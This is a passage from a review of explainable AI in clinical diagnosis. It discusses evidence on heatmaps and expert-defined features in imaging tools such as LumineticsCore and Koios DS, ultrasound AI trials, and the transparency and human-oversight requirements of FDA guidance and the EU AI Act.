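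Carlile and colleagues did not establish whether the overlay improved care. The physicians judged its influence themselves and could decline to answer, and the study had no comparison group. Nobody counted how often the overlay misled them, which could have been fairly often, because in earlier tests the algorithm had wrongly flagged 27% of X-rays without pneumonia. With that error rate, it may have been sensible for physicians to ignore the overlay most of the time.

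The algorithm estimated the probability of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) at every point of the X-ray, and the overlay's colours showed those estimates. The heatmap was therefore the prediction itself, although the review also calls it a Grad-CAM heatmap, which would make it a post-hoc explanation of a separate prediction. Because it marked a finding that physicians already use, it was closer to an expert feature than most heatmaps are. A physician could look at a red patch and ask whether the lung there was really consolidated.

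The two studies therefore can't show that expert features work in hospitals and heatmaps don't. The Danish clinicians rated usefulness on stored images, while the Californian physicians reported effects on their decisions about patients. The Californian study suggests that such measures can differ widely. Physicians agreed that the overlay was easy to use in 178 of the 202 responses, more than four times the number of responses in which they said it had influenced a decision.

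### Trials that could isolate the features

One registered trial has a comparison that both hospital studies lack, between AI that gives only a verdict and AI that also shows expert-defined features. MedPath's *AI Support in Novice's Decision-making for Ultrasound Fetal Weight Estimation* describes SCAN-AID, a Danish trial that randomly assigns 75 medical students to three groups. One group scans without AI. Another sees only "standard plane", "non-standard plane" or "off plane". The third also sees outlines and descriptions of the anatomy. One student from each group scans the same pregnant woman, and the main outcome is how far the student's estimate of fetal weight differs from an expert's.

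With 25 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference between the two displays (about 0.8 standard deviations by a standard calculation), although having students scan the same women should make smaller differences somewhat easier to detect. The trial tests beginners, whose needs differ from those of sonographers. The registry entry contains no results. A copy on Tundra Space's *Scan-AId* lists September 2024 as the planned completion date and May 2024 as the last update.

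A larger Danish trial assigns 92 clinicians to read fetal blood-flow images either with explained AI feedback or without it, according to MedPath's *Human-AI Collaborative Intelligence for Improving Fetal Flow Management*. Like many of the reader studies, it can measure the benefit of the whole system but not of the explanations alone, so it will provide less evidence about features.

Hospitals can run such experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, the researchers randomly chose one of two sonographers each day to scan with AI while the other scanned without it. Neither sonographer knew that the trial was about heart defects or which fetuses had them. The AI found standard planes and took measurements. A future trial could use the same design to compare a plain version of the AI with one that lists landmarks.

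Large-scale use without a control group provides weaker evidence. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* describes AI quality control at 34 hospitals in Guizhou province, China, covering 61,959 examinations over three years. The share of first-trimester scans that met the full standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1%. An increase that large makes it plausible that feedback on image quality changes how people scan, but training or closer supervision could also have contributed. The researchers caution that nobody has yet linked the better images to better outcomes for babies.

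A hospital can also adopt an AI system that explains its advice before anyone has tested the explanations in daily use. Zhongshan Hospital in China has used a model with built-in medical knowledge to recommend insulin doses since December 2022. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* rightly compares decisions made without AI, with AI advice alone, and with AI advice plus explanations, but it used only eight clinicians and the records of 40 patients, and the task was dosing rather than diagnosis.

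### An eye test built on lesions that nobody sees

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is the best-known approved product built on expert features, but it doesn't use them to persuade or inform a clinician. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018 as the first AI system to make a screening decision without a specialist interpreting the images.

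Staff at a general practice photograph both of the patient's eyes. The software checks the quality of the photographs, then runs separate detectors for signs that ophthalmologists have long used, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a result. The practice receives an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months, or a message that the photographs were inadequate, but no list of lesions to check.

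The pivotal trial (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A specialist reading centre determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images than the software had. The system detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, both above the targets set in advance (85% and 82.5%). No clinician saw the features or could overrule the result, so the trial could not test the effect of showing them to clinicians.

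The lesion detectors may still be valuable to developers and regulators. Engineers can test each one separately, and relying on named lesions may give partial protection against shortcuts, as in the KnoBo experiments. For patients and practice staff, the reason to rely on LumineticsCore is its measured accuracy, as advocates of validation over explanation would recommend.

### Ultrasound software that fills in the checklist

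Software for breast and thyroid ultrasound shows users expert-defined features. Samsung's S-Detect lists BI-RADS descriptors of a breast lesion, such as its shape, orientation and margin, beside a classification of "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant". Koios DS, which the FDA has cleared for both organs, assigns breast lesions to risk categories that correspond to BI-RADS. For thyroid nodules, it fills in the descriptors of TI-RADS, a scoring system from the American College of Radiology.

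TI-RADS is a fixed clinical rule, so a radiologist can follow the effect of each descriptor:

score = composition + echogenicity + shape + margin + echogenic foci

Echogenicity is how bright tissue appears on ultrasound, and echogenic foci are bright spots within it. A solid nodule gets 2 points, plus another 2 if it is darker than the surrounding thyroid. If nothing else is suspicious, the total is 4, and the guidelines recommend a biopsy only if the nodule measures at least 1.5 centimetres. Tiny bright spots, which can be calcium deposits typical of cancer, add 3 points. The total of 7 puts the nodule in the highest category, where the biopsy threshold is 1 centimetre. Whether a patient with a 1.2-centimetre nodule has a biopsy therefore depends on the descriptor for echogenic foci, so a radiologist with time to check only one descriptor should probably check that one.

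Koios DS can also adjust the TI-RADS result with a cancer-risk assessment that it derives directly from the image. That makes it a hybrid, and the radiologist can't check the adjustment.

Published tests of such products mostly compare radiologists with and without the whole system. In a 2020 study of Koios DS by Mango and colleagues, 15 physicians assessed 900 breast lesions, and their average AUC rose from 0.83 without the software to 0.87 with it. As in the reader studies that only compared using AI with not using it, the gain could come entirely from the software's verdict, which in this case is the risk category.

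Approval doesn't even guarantee that the system as a whole improves diagnosis. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises a trial of Prof. Valmed, a certified decision-support tool based on a language model. At seven hospitals, 82 physicians diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases before and after consulting either the tool or conventional search tools. Correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional search. The AI group needed 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the search group, and rated the support more highly. The tool doesn't use expert-defined features, but the trial shows that a certified tool can be faster and better liked than conventional search without improving accuracy any further.

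### What US rules require

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA issued guidance on this exemption in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. To meet the condition, the agency recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, logic, underlying data and validation in plain language. Expert-defined features could help developers do that.

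However, the exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images or signals such as ECGs, which rules out most diagnostic AI. A program that reads mammograms is therefore a medical device, and explaining its results clearly with BI-RADS features doesn't exempt it from FDA review.

The FDA assesses devices on evidence of their safety and effectiveness. In June 2024, it and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on the transparency of machine-learning devices. The principles, which are not binding, recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, and about its logic "when available". That wording allows for cases where developers can't explain a device's logic. Draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices similarly concentrates on labelling, including a device's inputs and outputs and how well it performs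 in different groups of patients.

The authorisation of LumineticsCore shows that a device need not display expert features at all.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess the device before sale. This covers most diagnostic software. Two of the Act's articles are relevant to expert features.

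Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that hospitals and other organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe any technical capability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider can comply without building a bottleneck model or listing any clinical findings.

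Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Expert features could help with interpretation, but the experiments with wrong advice do not establish that such features make clinicians less likely to accept errors.

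These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 would apply them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until 2 August 2028 at the latest. Until then, diagnostic software in the EU must still meet the existing medical device rules, which require clinical evidence and instructions for use.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. That right covers a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage but not diagnosis in general. The explanation must make clear the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but the Act does not require those elements to be findings a doctor would recognise.

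Ud Din and colleagues object to rules that treat explanations as a safety measure, because the evidence doesn't show that just any explanation makes AI safer. Their objection applies less directly to the American and European texts, which mainly require enough information to use a system properly and check its output, than to a manufacturer who presents a list of familiar findings as proof of effective oversight. A regulator could reasonably ask that manufacturer how many of the system's errors clinicians caught with the list and how many without it.
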